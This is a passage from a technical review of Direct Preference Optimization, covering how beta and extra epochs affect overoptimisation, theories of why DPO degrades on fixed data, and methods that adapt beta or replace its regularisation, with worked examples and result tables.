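A large beta is not enough to make long training safe. Castricato and colleagues and Parikh and colleagues both trained for three epochs with a beta of 0.5, but only Castricato and colleagues saw an improvement. The same beta was probably a weaker restraint in Parikh and colleagues' mathematics runs. Those runs used batches of 6 instead of 64, which means about ten times as many updates for the same number of pairs. Their responses were also mostly single sentences, which have to change more per token than a chatbot's full reply to reach the same margin.

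Beta seems to affect how much the extra epochs hurt. In the Reddit experiment, four epochs hurt much more at a beta of 0.005 than at 0.05. Kruzhilov's six-epoch runs on UltraFeedback also scored about 14 points higher at a beta of 0.02 than at 0.01. Neither experiment shows that a larger beta would have made DPO improve from one epoch to the next.

The task better explains the pink elephant result. The two replies in each pair were nearly the same apart from the forbidden topic, and Castricato and colleagues filtered out pairs in which the rewrite had failed to remove it. The labels were therefore much cleaner than human judgements of summaries, which left the policy few labelling errors to fit over repeated passes. The test measured exactly the behaviour that the policy was trained on, but it was narrow. GPT-4 only checked whether the reply mentioned the topic, so a reply could have become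 longer, vaguer or less helpful without scoring lower. In the Apertus searches, gains on one benchmark often came with losses on others, and the same could have happened here unnoticed.

The evidence is most direct for the loss. When Park and colleagues added one term to it, a length penalty, the win rate rose for two epochs instead of stalling in the first tenth of an epoch, with the same data and beta. χPO also kept more of its win rate than DPO on the same pairs, although it still lost 8.5 points over four epochs at a beta of 0.05. The χPO comparison covers three seeds per setting. The two-epoch result for the length penalty comes from one model and one dataset, with a judge known to favour longer responses.

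The *RainbowPO* result fits this explanation, because length normalisation also stops the policy from gaining much by writing more. Zhao and colleagues found that it produced shorter answers than ordinary DPO at every beta they tried. But their method also changes the reference model and the weighting of prompts, and a reward model helped form its preference pairs, which may have made the labels more consistent than human ones. Training ordinary and length-normalised DPO on those same pairs, for one, two and three epochs each, would show whether the longer run is worthwhile because of length normalisation.

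## Theories of why DPO gets worse on fixed data

In most of the experiments that lowered beta far enough or trained for long enough, DPO got worse, and a different loss often degraded less on the same pairs. Theorists have proposed three explanations: the DPO loss pushes margins up without limit, the pairs leave the probabilities of all other responses undetermined, and the KL penalty is too weak for responses that the data hardly cover. All three can be true at once, but they imply different things about beta and about which changes to the loss should help. A weakness of all three is that they describe the policy that exactly minimises the loss, while actual runs stop well before reaching it.

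### Margins that grow without limit

The DPO loss is lowest at a finite margin m if three out of four labellers prefer summary A, but if every label favours A, the loss −log σ(βm) keeps falling as m grows. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO's optimal policy then gives the rejected response a probability of zero at any positive beta. This is because a preference of 100% requires an infinite reward gap under the Bradley-Terry model, and dividing that gap by beta leaves it infinite.

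Small samples of labels are often unanimous, even though labellers as a whole rarely are. If 80% of labellers would choose A, three labels all favour A about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, which is always unanimous. In those datasets, a label for A gives the same loss whether 80% or 100% of labellers would choose A.

The researchers tested this with three possible responses and one comparison for each pair of them, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. The policy had one adjustable number per response and trained for 18,000 steps. DPO gave a a probability of 1 at every beta they tried. In a second test, DPO drove the probability of a response that never won to zero. (The dataset printed for the second test contains only a and b, each winning once. With those data the third response's parameter would never have changed, so this is probably a misprint.)

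RLHF trains its reward model with the same logistic loss, so in principle it has the same problem. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF avoids it in practice because the reward model underfits and assigns finite scores, which the KL penalty can offset. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental regularisation.

#### The squared loss in IPO

To restore beta's influence, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues generalised the RLHF objective by replacing the reward with a function Ψ of the probability q that one response beats another:

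maximise E[Ψ(q)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log(q / (1 − q)). This function has no upper limit and rises steeply as q approaches 1, so raising the chance of winning from 99% to 99.33% increases Ψ as much as raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, which cannot exceed 1.

IPO's loss follows from counting each pair twice. Read in one order, the pair is a win and the margin should be 1/β. Read in the other order, it is a loss and the margin should be zero. Minimising the sum of the two squared errors is the same as minimising

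L = (m − 1/(2β))²

so a unanimous label now leads to a finite margin. With two responses, a uniform reference model and a preference that always goes the same way, the preferred response's optimal probability is σ(1/(2β)). That is 0.52 at a beta of 5, 0.73 at 0.5 and 0.99995 at 0.05. Beta controls the outcome again, but at 0.05 the optimum is almost as extreme as DPO's.

Unlimited margins do not appear to be the whole problem. IPO, which has a finite target margin, resisted overoptimisation better than DPO in the Pythia experiments, but Tang and colleagues found that offline IPO also improved and then deteriorated as the KL divergence grew.

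The argument also assumes that the policy can fit every pair separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit its margins. Fitting individual labels is easier when the model sees each pair several times, so this theory explains damage in later epochs better than it explains a decline within the first.

#### Preferences that no reward can describe

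The Bradley-Terry model can fail even when labellers disagree. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time. Under the model, the log-odds add, so A should beat C 90% of the time. If labellers choose A over C only 80% of the time, no set of rewards fits all three figures. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this mismatch by adding the log-odds around each triangle of responses. The sum is zero if rewards can describe the preferences, and 0.81 in this example. The paper proves that the mismatch limits how low DPO's loss can go, and a larger network does not remove the limit.

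Because this limit is the same at every stage of training, it can explain why a well-fitted policy is imperfect, but not why a policy gets worse. Their bounds also require finite log-odds, which excludes the unanimous preferences that lead to infinite margins.

### Responses that the pairs leave undetermined

Even with a finite margin, the loss does not determine the probabilities of most responses. In their study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues show this by writing each preference pair as a row with one column for every possible response to every prompt. The row has +1 for the chosen response, −1 for the rejected one and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying it by the policy's log-ratios gives the margin.

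For a dataset that compares only the first two of three responses, the data matrix has a single row, (1, −1, 0). Its null space consists of the changes to the log-ratios that leave the margin unchanged. Requiring probabilities to add up to 1 removes only one degree of freedom per prompt. The Reddit dataset has about 92,000 rows and far more columns, so a huge number of policies have exactly the same loss, including some that put most of their probability on responses nobody has judged.

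The argument relies only on the loss being a function of margins, so it also applies to IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example in their appendix where the reference model is uniform over three responses and the data cover only two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, however much probability the third receives. Their proof of a unique optimum requires the data to cover every response that the reference model can produce. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the same objection, that IPO keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its original value but doesn't keep the individual probabilities near theirs.

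#### Degenerate optima

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, show how bad these solutions can be despite minimising the DPO loss. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each response. A policy then minimises the loss if the probability of every rejected response approaches zero and every chosen response keeps some positive probability, however small. This policy could, for example, produce the chosen responses one time in a billion and otherwise produce text found nowhere in the dataset. Beta can slow the approach to such a policy but does not rule it out.

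However, training may never reach such a policy, even though the policy minimises the loss. If the policy has one parameter per response and trains on a single pair, each step of gradient descent raises the chosen response's parameter, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount and leaves the others unchanged, so the chosen response becomes more likely. Probability can move from the chosen response to responses outside the data only if responses share parameters, as they do in any language model.

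Fisch and colleagues study the simplest case of sharing, a bag-of-words model, which draws each word independently and ignores order. Suppose it has a vocabulary of ten equally likely words, the chosen response is "warm and dry today" and the rejected one is "warm and wet today". The two differ in a single word, so DPO makes "dry" likelier and "wet" less likely wherever they occur. The response that benefits most is "dry dry dry dry". The table shows the probabilities at the margins that express a 75% preference:

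| Beta | Margin | Probability of the chosen response | Probability of "dry dry dry dry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.00018 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.00000006 | 0.88 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 5 × 10^−15 | 0.9995 |

The chosen response's probability rises slightly at a beta of 0.5 but falls almost to zero at 0.05, even though the policy has learned exactly the intended preference. The labels in this example are not unanimous and the margins are finite, so this collapse is a different problem from the one IPO addresses.

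Fisch and colleagues prove that in this model an upper limit on the chosen response's probability falls throughout training. The limit starts at 1, far above the actual probability, so the probability can still rise early on, as it does in the table. They also show that the chosen response loses more probability when the two responses are similar. If the pair in the example shared no words, the chosen response's probability would rise to 0.0034 at a margin of 22. Stopping early is therefore a compromise, because similar pairs degenerate while the policy is still learning from dissimilar ones.

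Real language models take context into account, so they can learn to prefer "dry" after "warm and" without preferring it everywhere. This may be why training on nearly identical pairs did no visible damage over three epochs in the pink elephant experiment. But that experiment used a beta of 0.5, at which even the bag-of-words model shows no damage, so beta could also explain the result.

#### A test with one preference

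Rafailov and colleagues looked for the drift in a small recurrent neural network that, like a language model, builds a sequence one step at a time, choosing one of three actions at each step. They first trained it to imitate one sequence, then trained it on a single preference for that sequence over another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair and made both sequences in the pair less likely.

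This test is better evidence than the null-space argument alone because it shows gradient-based training reaching poor solutions. It also shows that the drift doesn't depend on the logistic loss. But training on one preference repeats it constantly, which is closer to hundreds of epochs on a tiny dataset than to one pass through 92,000 pairs, so it is hard to tell from this test how large the drift would be in an ordinary run.

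### Why the chosen response becomes less likely

The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. This happens easily because two responses to the same prompt usually share many tokens, so an update that lowers the rejected response's probability can lower the chosen one's too.

Wills and colleagues show that a low loss guarantees little. They measure accuracy as the share of pairs in which the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one, compared with the reference model. If the loss is within 0.005 of its minimum, this accuracy is within 10 percentage points of the best possible. But a policy can have perfect accuracy while both responses in every pair become less likely, which helps explain why ranking accuracy predicted win rate so poorly.

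Rafailov and colleagues reply that the policy cannot improve without some fall in the average log-ratio of the chosen responses. If the reference model writes responses like the chosen ones, this average has to fall whenever the policy moves, whether towards better responses or worse ones. In the Pythia experiments, the best summaries came with an intermediate fall.

The size of the fall matters. If the log-probability of a 200-token response falls by 10, the average token becomes only about 5% less likely, and a policy could lose that much by spreading probability over other good answers. In a degenerate solution, the log-probability can fall without limit. The reply is also weaker for datasets whose chosen responses came from other models, because the reference model may not produce anything like them, and good training could raise their probability. In either case, it matters most where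 the lost probability went, and finding out requires sampling from the policy.

### Weak regularisation where coverage is poor

Huang and colleagues approach the problem from the theory of offline reinforcement learning. DPO's implicit reward is an estimate from limited data. It may be accurate on average for responses like those in the dataset and badly wrong for others. They measure how far a policy π relies on the others with a coverage coefficient:

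C(π) = E[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the average is over the policy's own responses. The reference model appears in the denominator because the theory assumes that it wrote both responses in every pair. The coefficient is 1 for the reference model itself and grows as a policy favours responses that are rare in the data. For the three responses with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the optimal policy has a coefficient of 1.02 at a beta of 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.05. A policy that always gives the third response has a coefficient of 10.

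The coefficient limits how much the reward's errors can grow. If the typical error is ε on the reference model's responses, the average error on the policy's responses is at most about ε√C(π). With a coefficient of 100, an error of 0.05 can become 0.5. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same probability ratio, so it can stay small even when this limit is large. For example, if a policy raises one response from a probability of one in a million to 1% and scales down all the others by the same factor, the KL divergence is only about 0.08 but the coverage coefficient is about 101.

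#### Guarantees for one policy or for all

Theorists bound how far the trained policy's true reward can fall below that of some comparison policy π*, such as the best one that the data cover well. In a single-policy guarantee, the bound depends only on how well the data cover π*. The reference model has a coverage coefficient of 1, so under this guarantee, with enough data, the trained policy cannot be much worse than the model it started from. In an all-policy guarantee, the bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the network could represent, even if the data cover π* well. DPO has only an all-policy guarantee, because it treats its estimated reward as equally reliable everywhere.

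The difference shows up in how far each method's optimal policy can raise a response's probability. If true rewards lie between 0 and R, KL regularisation allows an increase by a factor of up to about exp(R/β). Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, allows a factor of about 1 + R/β, up to a constant. For a maximum reward of 1, the limits are:

| Beta | KL regularisation (DPO) | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 3 |
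| 0.1 | About 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | About 485 million | 21 |
| 0.005 | About 7 × 10^86 | 201 |

A maximum reward of 1 is modest, because the best response then beats the worst only 73% of the time. A factor of 485 million is also quite possible for text, because even a short summary can have a probability of one in a billion before training. In Kruzhilov's run at a beta of 0.04, the KL divergence was 0.13 per token, which adds up to 26 over 200 tokens. An average log-ratio of 26 corresponds to a factor of about 200 billion.

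χPO limits only increases. Both methods allow a response's probability to fall by a factor of about exp(R/β), so χPO does not stop rejected responses from almost disappearing.

#### The χPO loss

The method replaces the KL penalty with a stricter one based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between the ratio z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) and 1. A general version of DPO's derivation covers both. Suppose the penalty is β times the average of some function f(z) over the reference model's responses. At the optimum, a small shift of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective, so the reward must satisfy

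r(x, y) = β f′(z) + a term that depends only on the prompt

For the KL divergence, f(z) = z log z and f′(z) = log z + 1. The constant 1 cancels when the loss subtracts one response's reward from the other's, leaving DPO's log-ratio. For the χ² divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 and f′(z) = z − 1. The best policy under this penalty can give some responses zero probability, and the formula for the reward then fails.

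Huang and colleagues avoid this by adding the two penalties together. The derivative of the sum is

φ(z) = z + log z

As z approaches zero, log z goes to minus infinity, which keeps every probability positive. The χPO loss for a pair is

L = −log σ(clip[βφ(z_chosen) − βφ(z_rejected)])

where clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R. The extra z makes little difference to responses that have become less likely and a large difference to those that have become more likely. If a response is a tenth as likely as before, log z is −2.3 and φ(z) is −2.2. If it is ten times as likely, log z is 2.3 but φ(z) is 12.3. A modest rise in probability is therefore enough to express a strong preference, and the loss has less reason to push it higher.

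#### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference model wrote all the responses, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that no two responses to the same prompt differ by more than V in implicit reward. With n pairs and N possible policies, the trained policy π̂ then satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a constant factor and for every π* at once:

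J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ V exp(2R) √(C(π*) log(N/δ)/n) + β C(π*) + V² exp(4R) log(N/δ)/(βn)

J is the average true reward. The β C(π*) term is the reward lost by holding the policy too close to the reference model, and the last term, which grows as beta shrinks, is the reward lost to overoptimisation. At the best beta for a given π*, both are no larger than the square-root term, so the shortfall depends only on the coverage of π*.

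That best beta is proportional to 1/√(n C(π*)), so four times as many pairs would halve it. By this reasoning, a single default such as 0.05 cannot suit datasets of every size. Nobody can calculate the best value in advance, because it depends on how well the data cover a policy that is not yet known. Choosing beta from the number of pairs alone still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one, with C(π*) in place of its square root.

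#### An example with a wrong reward

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt and four responses. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs. The reference model gives a safe response, with a reward of 0.5, half the time and a worthless one almost all the rest. It gives each of the other two responses once in 2,000 samples. One of these has a reward of 1 and the other is worth nothing.

There is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data. In that case, a learner given only the information that one of the two is excellent and the other worthless has to guess which is which. If it guesses wrong, DPO's optimal policy at a beta of 0.05 gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and the safe one 4%. Its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. With the same wrong guess and beta, χPO gives the safe response more than 99% of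 the time, and its average true reward is almost 0.5.

In this example, DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the dataset, the safe one and the common worthless one, because it extrapolates a high reward to a response outside the dataset. χPO instead makes the safe response more likely.

In this case, a larger beta would make DPO work. With beta at about 0.15, its policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and earns 0.47. Huang and colleagues give a more complex example in which no beta works, because any value large enough to prevent overoptimisation also prevents useful learning. These examples prove that DPO can fail where χPO succeeds, but they don't show how often real preference data resemble them.

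#### How far the theory reaches

The bound is far too loose to set beta for a language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has about 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so log N is about 11 billion. With 92,900 pairs and R, V and C(π*) all equal to 1, the square-root term alone exceeds 2,500, although the shortfall can never exceed 1. The theorem is more useful for predicting the direction of effects: a lower beta increases the risk of overoptimisation, and more data or better coverage reduces it. This is consistent with the rise and then fall in win rate as beta decreases, and with the advantage of online training, in which the data change with the policy.

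The assumption that the reference model wrote the responses also often fails. Barla and colleagues note that many models, including GPT-4, wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so χPO's guarantee does not apply to that dataset. It does not apply to Huang and colleagues' own Reddit experiment either, because Stiennon and colleagues collected those comparisons from other models years before Pythia existed. χPO still held up better than DPO in that experiment, so it may work outside the conditions of its proof.

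Barla and colleagues define coverage relative to whatever process produced the data, and prove a single-policy guarantee for their ensemble method that doesn't require knowing that process. Their proof treats prompts and responses as entries in a finite table, with no parameters shared between them. They list as an open problem the combination of a general network and an unknown source of responses, which is the setting of most offline DPO runs.

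### Training time before the optimum

None of these results describes a policy after exactly one epoch. When a unanimous pair is trained alone with plain gradient descent, its margin m grows towards infinity. Once βm is large, each doubling of the number of steps adds about (log 2)/β to the margin, which is about 7 at a beta of 0.1, 14 at 0.05 and 139 at 0.005. Extra epochs should therefore move the policy much further when beta is small. This agrees with the Reddit experiment, where four epochs of training did far more damage at 0.005 than at 0.05. The exact numbers won't hold in real training, because pairs share parameters and Adam enlarges the steps when gradients shrink.

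Memorising repeated pairs cannot explain the decline that began within the first epoch of the same experiment. Drift through shared parameters can begin that early, because thousands of different pairs can all push the probability of the same word, or the same preference for length, in the same direction. Poor coverage can also harm the policy in the first epoch, once the policy has moved far enough for errors in its implicit reward to matter.

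Coverage theory has no variable for training time, so it predicts the same result after one epoch as after four. It can be connected to practice by treating early stopping as regularisation. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a way to limit overfitting, and Gao and colleagues found that in PPO it had much the same effect as a stronger KL penalty. If this also holds for DPO, training for a single epoch at a beta of 0.05 works partly because it ends before the policy gets near an optimum that the theories predict would be bad. No theorem yet shows how many steps are safe at a given beta.

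Experiments could separate these explanations by training on repeated pairs in one run and fresh pairs in another, for the same number of steps. If quality fell only with repeated pairs, the likely cause would be margins growing on individual labels. If it fell just as much with fresh pairs from the same source, shared parameters or poor coverage would be more likely. Replacing some of the fresh pairs with judged samples from the current policy would test coverage directly, but it would also make the method partly online.

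## Methods that adapt beta or replace DPO's regularisation

If DPO is fragile because it uses a single fixed beta, a method that varies beta during training should beat even DPO trained with the best fixed beta. Researchers who proposed such methods often compared them with DPO only at a beta of 0.1. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of adapting beta from that of moving away from a value that may not have suited the data.

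### Adjusting beta for each batch

Wu and colleagues designed β-DPO after finding that a low beta suited pairs of similar quality and a higher one suited pairs that were far apart. The method measures how far apart the responses are by the policy's own scaled margin, M, which is the margin multiplied by a base value β₀, usually 0.1. Each batch gets its own beta:

β = β₀ [1 + α(M̄ − M₀)]

M̄ is the batch's average M, M₀ is a running average over recent batches, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose α is 0.6, M₀ is 0.5 and the new batch averages 0.8. The running average becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53, and beta becomes 0.116. If the new batch averaged 0.2 instead, beta would be 0.084.

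Because M₀ follows the recent average, beta keeps returning to about β₀. The method can vary beta between batches, but it cannot correct a badly chosen β₀.

β-DPO also filters the data. It keeps 80% of each batch, drawn at random with weights that favour pairs whose M is close to the running average. A pair two standard deviations away has about 14% of the weight of a typical pair. The filter is meant to remove probable labelling errors and pairs that are too easy to teach the policy anything.

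Wu and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives win rates in per cent for three sizes of Pythia model:

| Method | 410M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta fixed at 0.1 | 26.2 | 42.8 | 51.5 |
| Adaptive beta only | 27.2 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
| Filter only | 29.0 | – | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 48.7 | 57.1 |

The full method gained 4 to 6 points, but adaptive beta alone gained only 0.7 points on the 1.4B model. In the fixed-beta tests on the same model and data, using a beta of 0.1 instead of 0.5 gained about 9 points, so choosing a reasonable fixed value mattered far more than adapting it.

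The gain looks much larger on Reddit summaries. DPO's win rate fell to 25% when the sampling temperature, which controls how random generation is, was raised from 0 to 1. β-DPO's win rate at temperature 1 was 54%. However, DPO may have used the default beta of 0.1 here too, a fifth of the 0.5 used in the original DPO experiment on this task. A run at 0.5 would show how much of the gap a stronger fixed penalty could close.

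Adapting beta also failed to prevent a drop in win rate when the share of wide-gap pairs rose from 10% to 40%. The win rate fell from 57.7% to 34.9% with adaptive beta and from 50.2% to 29.2% with DPO. The comparison did not include a larger fixed beta, which is the obvious alternative for such data.

The new settings also need some tuning. An α between 0.6 and 1.0 usually worked best. The 2.8B model did best when the filter removed 30% of pairs, and the 410M model when it removed 50%. Wu and colleagues advise tuning this share for each application, although they describe the method as insensitive to the filter.

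### Adjusting beta for each pair

A version of β-DPO that set beta separately for each pair won only 16.8% of comparisons when 40% of the pairs were wide-gap, well below ordinary DPO. This may be because the formula can make beta zero or negative. With α at 0.6, a pair whose M is 1.67 below the running average gets a beta of zero. A pair further below gets a negative beta, which would train the policy towards the rejected response unless the code sets a lower limit on beta.

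Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, avoid this by changing beta very slightly at each step. Their method, ε-DPO, estimates whether a policy trained with a slightly different beta would separate the two responses better. Training that policy for every pair would be far too slow, so they approximate it from the logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If f is the policy's logits and f_ref the reference model's, the estimates are

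lower beta, β/(1 + ε): (1 + ε)f − εf_ref

higher beta, β/(1 − ε): (1 − ε)f + εf_ref

The method then compares the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses at the lower, current and higher beta. If the gap widens steadily as beta falls, the pair gets the lower value. If it widens steadily as beta rises, the pair gets the higher value. Otherwise, the pair keeps the current beta. The average beta across the batch becomes the current beta for the next step. DPO already runs both models on each response, so the test needs no extra passes.

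When ε is small, the test simplifies to comparing the pair's margin with the difference between two KL totals. Each total is the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token predictions, summed over the positions in one response. The pair gets a lower beta if its margin is greater than the chosen response's total minus the rejected response's total. Pairs that the policy already separates well therefore tend to get a lower beta, as Lee and colleagues measured.

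Lee and colleagues adjust beta in the opposite direction to Wu and colleagues' β-DPO, which raises beta when margins are large. Both teams report gains, so the gains may not depend on the direction of the adjustment. Wu and colleagues see a higher beta as making updates more cautious, while Lee and colleagues use it to strengthen the signal from pairs that confuse the policy. Under DPO's gradient formula, a slight rise in beta strengthens a pair's gradient when beta times the margin is below about 1.28 and weakens it above that.

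With ε at 0.01, the highest and lowest betas in an ε-DPO batch differ by only 2%, but the shared beta can drift much further during training. If 60 pairs in a batch of 128 get the lower value and 40 get the higher one, the average falls by 0.15%. If every batch had the same split, beta would halve over 470 steps. Much of the benefit could therefore come from a gradual fall in beta for all pairs. A DPO run that followed the same beta schedule without per-pair adjustments would test this.

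On AlpacaEval 2, ε-DPO beat DPO's length-corrected win rate by 6.1 points with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and by 8.8 points with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Lee and colleagues took the DPO scores from the SimPO paper rather than rerunning them. Their fairest comparison is on Anthropic's dialogue data, where they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with both methods at starting betas of 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The best ε-DPO run beat the best DPO run, which is direct evidence that ε-DPO improves on choosing the best of those four fixed values. The starting beta still affected the result, so it still has to be chosen.

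### Treating beta as a distribution

People differ in how strongly they hold a preference, even when they choose the same response. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, represent this by drawing beta from a probability distribution and averaging the predicted preference over it:

L = −log E[σ(βm)]

Training adjusts the distribution along with the policy. One version uses a log-normal distribution, with its average estimated from 16 random draws per update, and added about 2% to the training time. The other uses a gamma distribution, whose average has an exact formula, and added about 10%.

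If the average is over two equally likely values of beta, 0.05 and 0.15, the gradient at a margin of 60 is nearly five times as large as with a fixed beta of 0.1, because the lower value keeps the loss from flattening. At a margin of −60, it is about half as large. Pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong, some of which are mislabelled, therefore affect it less. But training keeps widening the margins of correctly ranked pairs, as it would with a lower fixed beta.

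Imai and colleagues used DPO at a beta of 0.1 as their only fixed-beta comparator. The table gives win rates against the fine-tuned model each run started from, in per cent. PRISM and Community Alignment contain preferences from deliberately varied groups of people:

| Dataset and model | DPO | Log-normal | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
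| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic dialogue, Llama 1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The gamma version gained almost 12 points in one setting and lost almost 17 in another, so the choice of distribution can matter as much as the choice of beta.

The gains are also uncertain. In the appendix's fuller results, DPO scores 58.7% on PRISM with the Pythia model, not 51.1%, which cuts the gamma version's lead there from 11.2 points to 5.3. In the same results, a log-normal distribution over beta scored 63.5% when it stayed fixed during training and 61.0% when it was learned at the recommended learning rate. Using a distribution therefore improved on DPO in that setting, but learning it did not improve on keeping it fixed.

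Imai and colleagues also report larger log-probability gaps between chosen and rejected responses across demographic groups, which they interpret as better preservation of each group's preferences. But weaker regularisation also widens these gaps, so a sweep over fixed betas is necessary to tell the two explanations apart.

### Adapting the target margin

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents RMiPO, a method that starts from SimPO's length-normalised loss. RMiPO fixes beta at 2 but sets the target reward margin, γ, separately for each pair.

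It does so using pointwise mutual information, log(π(y|x)/π(y)), which measures how much the prompt raises a response's probability. A stock reply such as "That's a great question" is likely after almost any prompt, so it scores low. If Δ is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, then

γ = 0.3 + 1.3 exp(−max(0, Δ))

The target is 1.6 when Δ is zero or negative, 0.78 when Δ is 1 and 0.36 when Δ is 3. The required margin is therefore larger for pairs that the policy separates poorly.

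Liao and colleagues justify adapting γ by arguing that beta changes only the size and steepness of the gradient, not the point where training settles. But beta does change that point when labels conflict. For example, if γ is zero and three out of four labellers prefer summary A, training settles where beta times the gap in average log-probability equals ln 3, so halving beta doubles the gap.

Still, RMiPO's length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were higher than DPO's, by 8.8 points with the Llama model and 11.3 with the Mistral one. Most of this advantage seems to come from changes to the loss other than the schedule for γ, since removing the schedule lowered the scores by only 1.9 and 0.9 points. *SimPER*, an earlier loss with neither beta nor γ, came within 0.6 points of RMiPO on both models.

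The method also replaces one setting with two, the limits on γ. Widening them from 0.3–1.6 to 0–2 raised the Llama score from 49.1% to 50.4%, and narrowing them to 1.0–1.2 lowered it to 47.5%. These changes are much smaller than the drop that a bad beta caused for DPO in the same study. On MT-Bench, which scores answers from 1 to 10, DPO did fairly well with a Mistral base model only at a beta of 0.01, and some other values left the model below its starting score of 6.3. In the main results, DPO scores 7.3 and RMiPO scores 7.5. If the DPO score comes from a well-chosen beta, that choice raised the score by at least a point over those poor values, and RMiPO added another 0.2. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that RMiPO also needs a reasonable beta.

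### Combining several cautious models

PEPO, the ensemble method of Barla and colleagues, limits overoptimisation by treating disagreement between models as a sign of unreliable data. It divides the preference pairs into separate parts and trains a small set of LoRA weights on each. To generate a response, it takes the lowest probability that any model assigns to each possible next token and rescales these probabilities to sum to 1.

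Suppose one model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The lower probabilities for each token are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The second token becomes the most likely, although it was not the most likely under either model, because it is the only one to which both models give a probability of at least 0.2.

One form of PEPO's guarantee limits how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy, with a bound that does not contain beta and holds at every positive beta. Beta still determines which policy is best, because the shortfall is measured in reward minus the KL penalty. The proof needs an ensemble whose size grows with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. For 30-token summaries with a 50,000-token vocabulary, the formula requires roughly 2,300 models, but Barla and colleagues used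 between two and four.

They compared PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, which keeps up the probability of responses in the dataset. The table gives each method's win rate over its starting model at its best epoch, in per cent:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1 ± 1.5 | 70.7 ± 1.6 | 69.7 ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2 ± 1.2 | 82.8 ± 1.3 | 72.4 ± 1.6 |

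PEPO's lead over χPO is several times the standard error, but all runs used a single seed and a beta of 0.1. χPO might have performed better with a lower beta, since it regularises more strongly than DPO at the same beta.

The results also don't show that caution is what makes PEPO work. An alternative version uses the models' average probability minus a multiple of their standard deviation. The theory requires a multiple of about 1.4 for three models, but 0.1 worked better in practice, and that is close to a plain average. Combining several models might help even without penalising disagreement, and an ensemble of ordinary DPO models would be the natural control.

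Training PEPO takes about as much GPU time as training DPO. An epoch took 0.9 hours with four models on four GPUs, compared with 3.6 hours on one GPU, so the total GPU time did not change. Generation takes more compute because every model has to process each token. Sampling exactly from the distribution in the theory took about 80 hours for the 805 test prompts, compared with 1.25 hours for the token-by-token approximation. PEPO also produces an ensemble rather than a single model, which makes it unsuitable as an intermediate stage of training.

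The number of models now needs careful tuning. The win rate still fell with further training when there were too few models, and each model had too little data when there were too many. Llama needed three, while two were enough for the 7B models.

### Changing the reference model

DPO measures the policy's progress relative to the reference model, even on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss on these pairs can flatten before the policy learns to prefer the chosen response. Suppose the chosen response's log-probability is 60 below the rejected one's under the reference model and 20 below under the policy. The policy still prefers the rejected response, but its margin relative to the reference model is already 40. At a beta of 0.05, the pair's weight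 in the gradient has fallen to 0.12.

Their method, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on such pairs by setting its negative gap to zero. The weight in the example becomes 0.73, and training continues until the policy itself prefers the chosen response. On other pairs, HyPO is identical to DPO. It adds no new setting by default. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, which would raise a score of 20% to about 28%.

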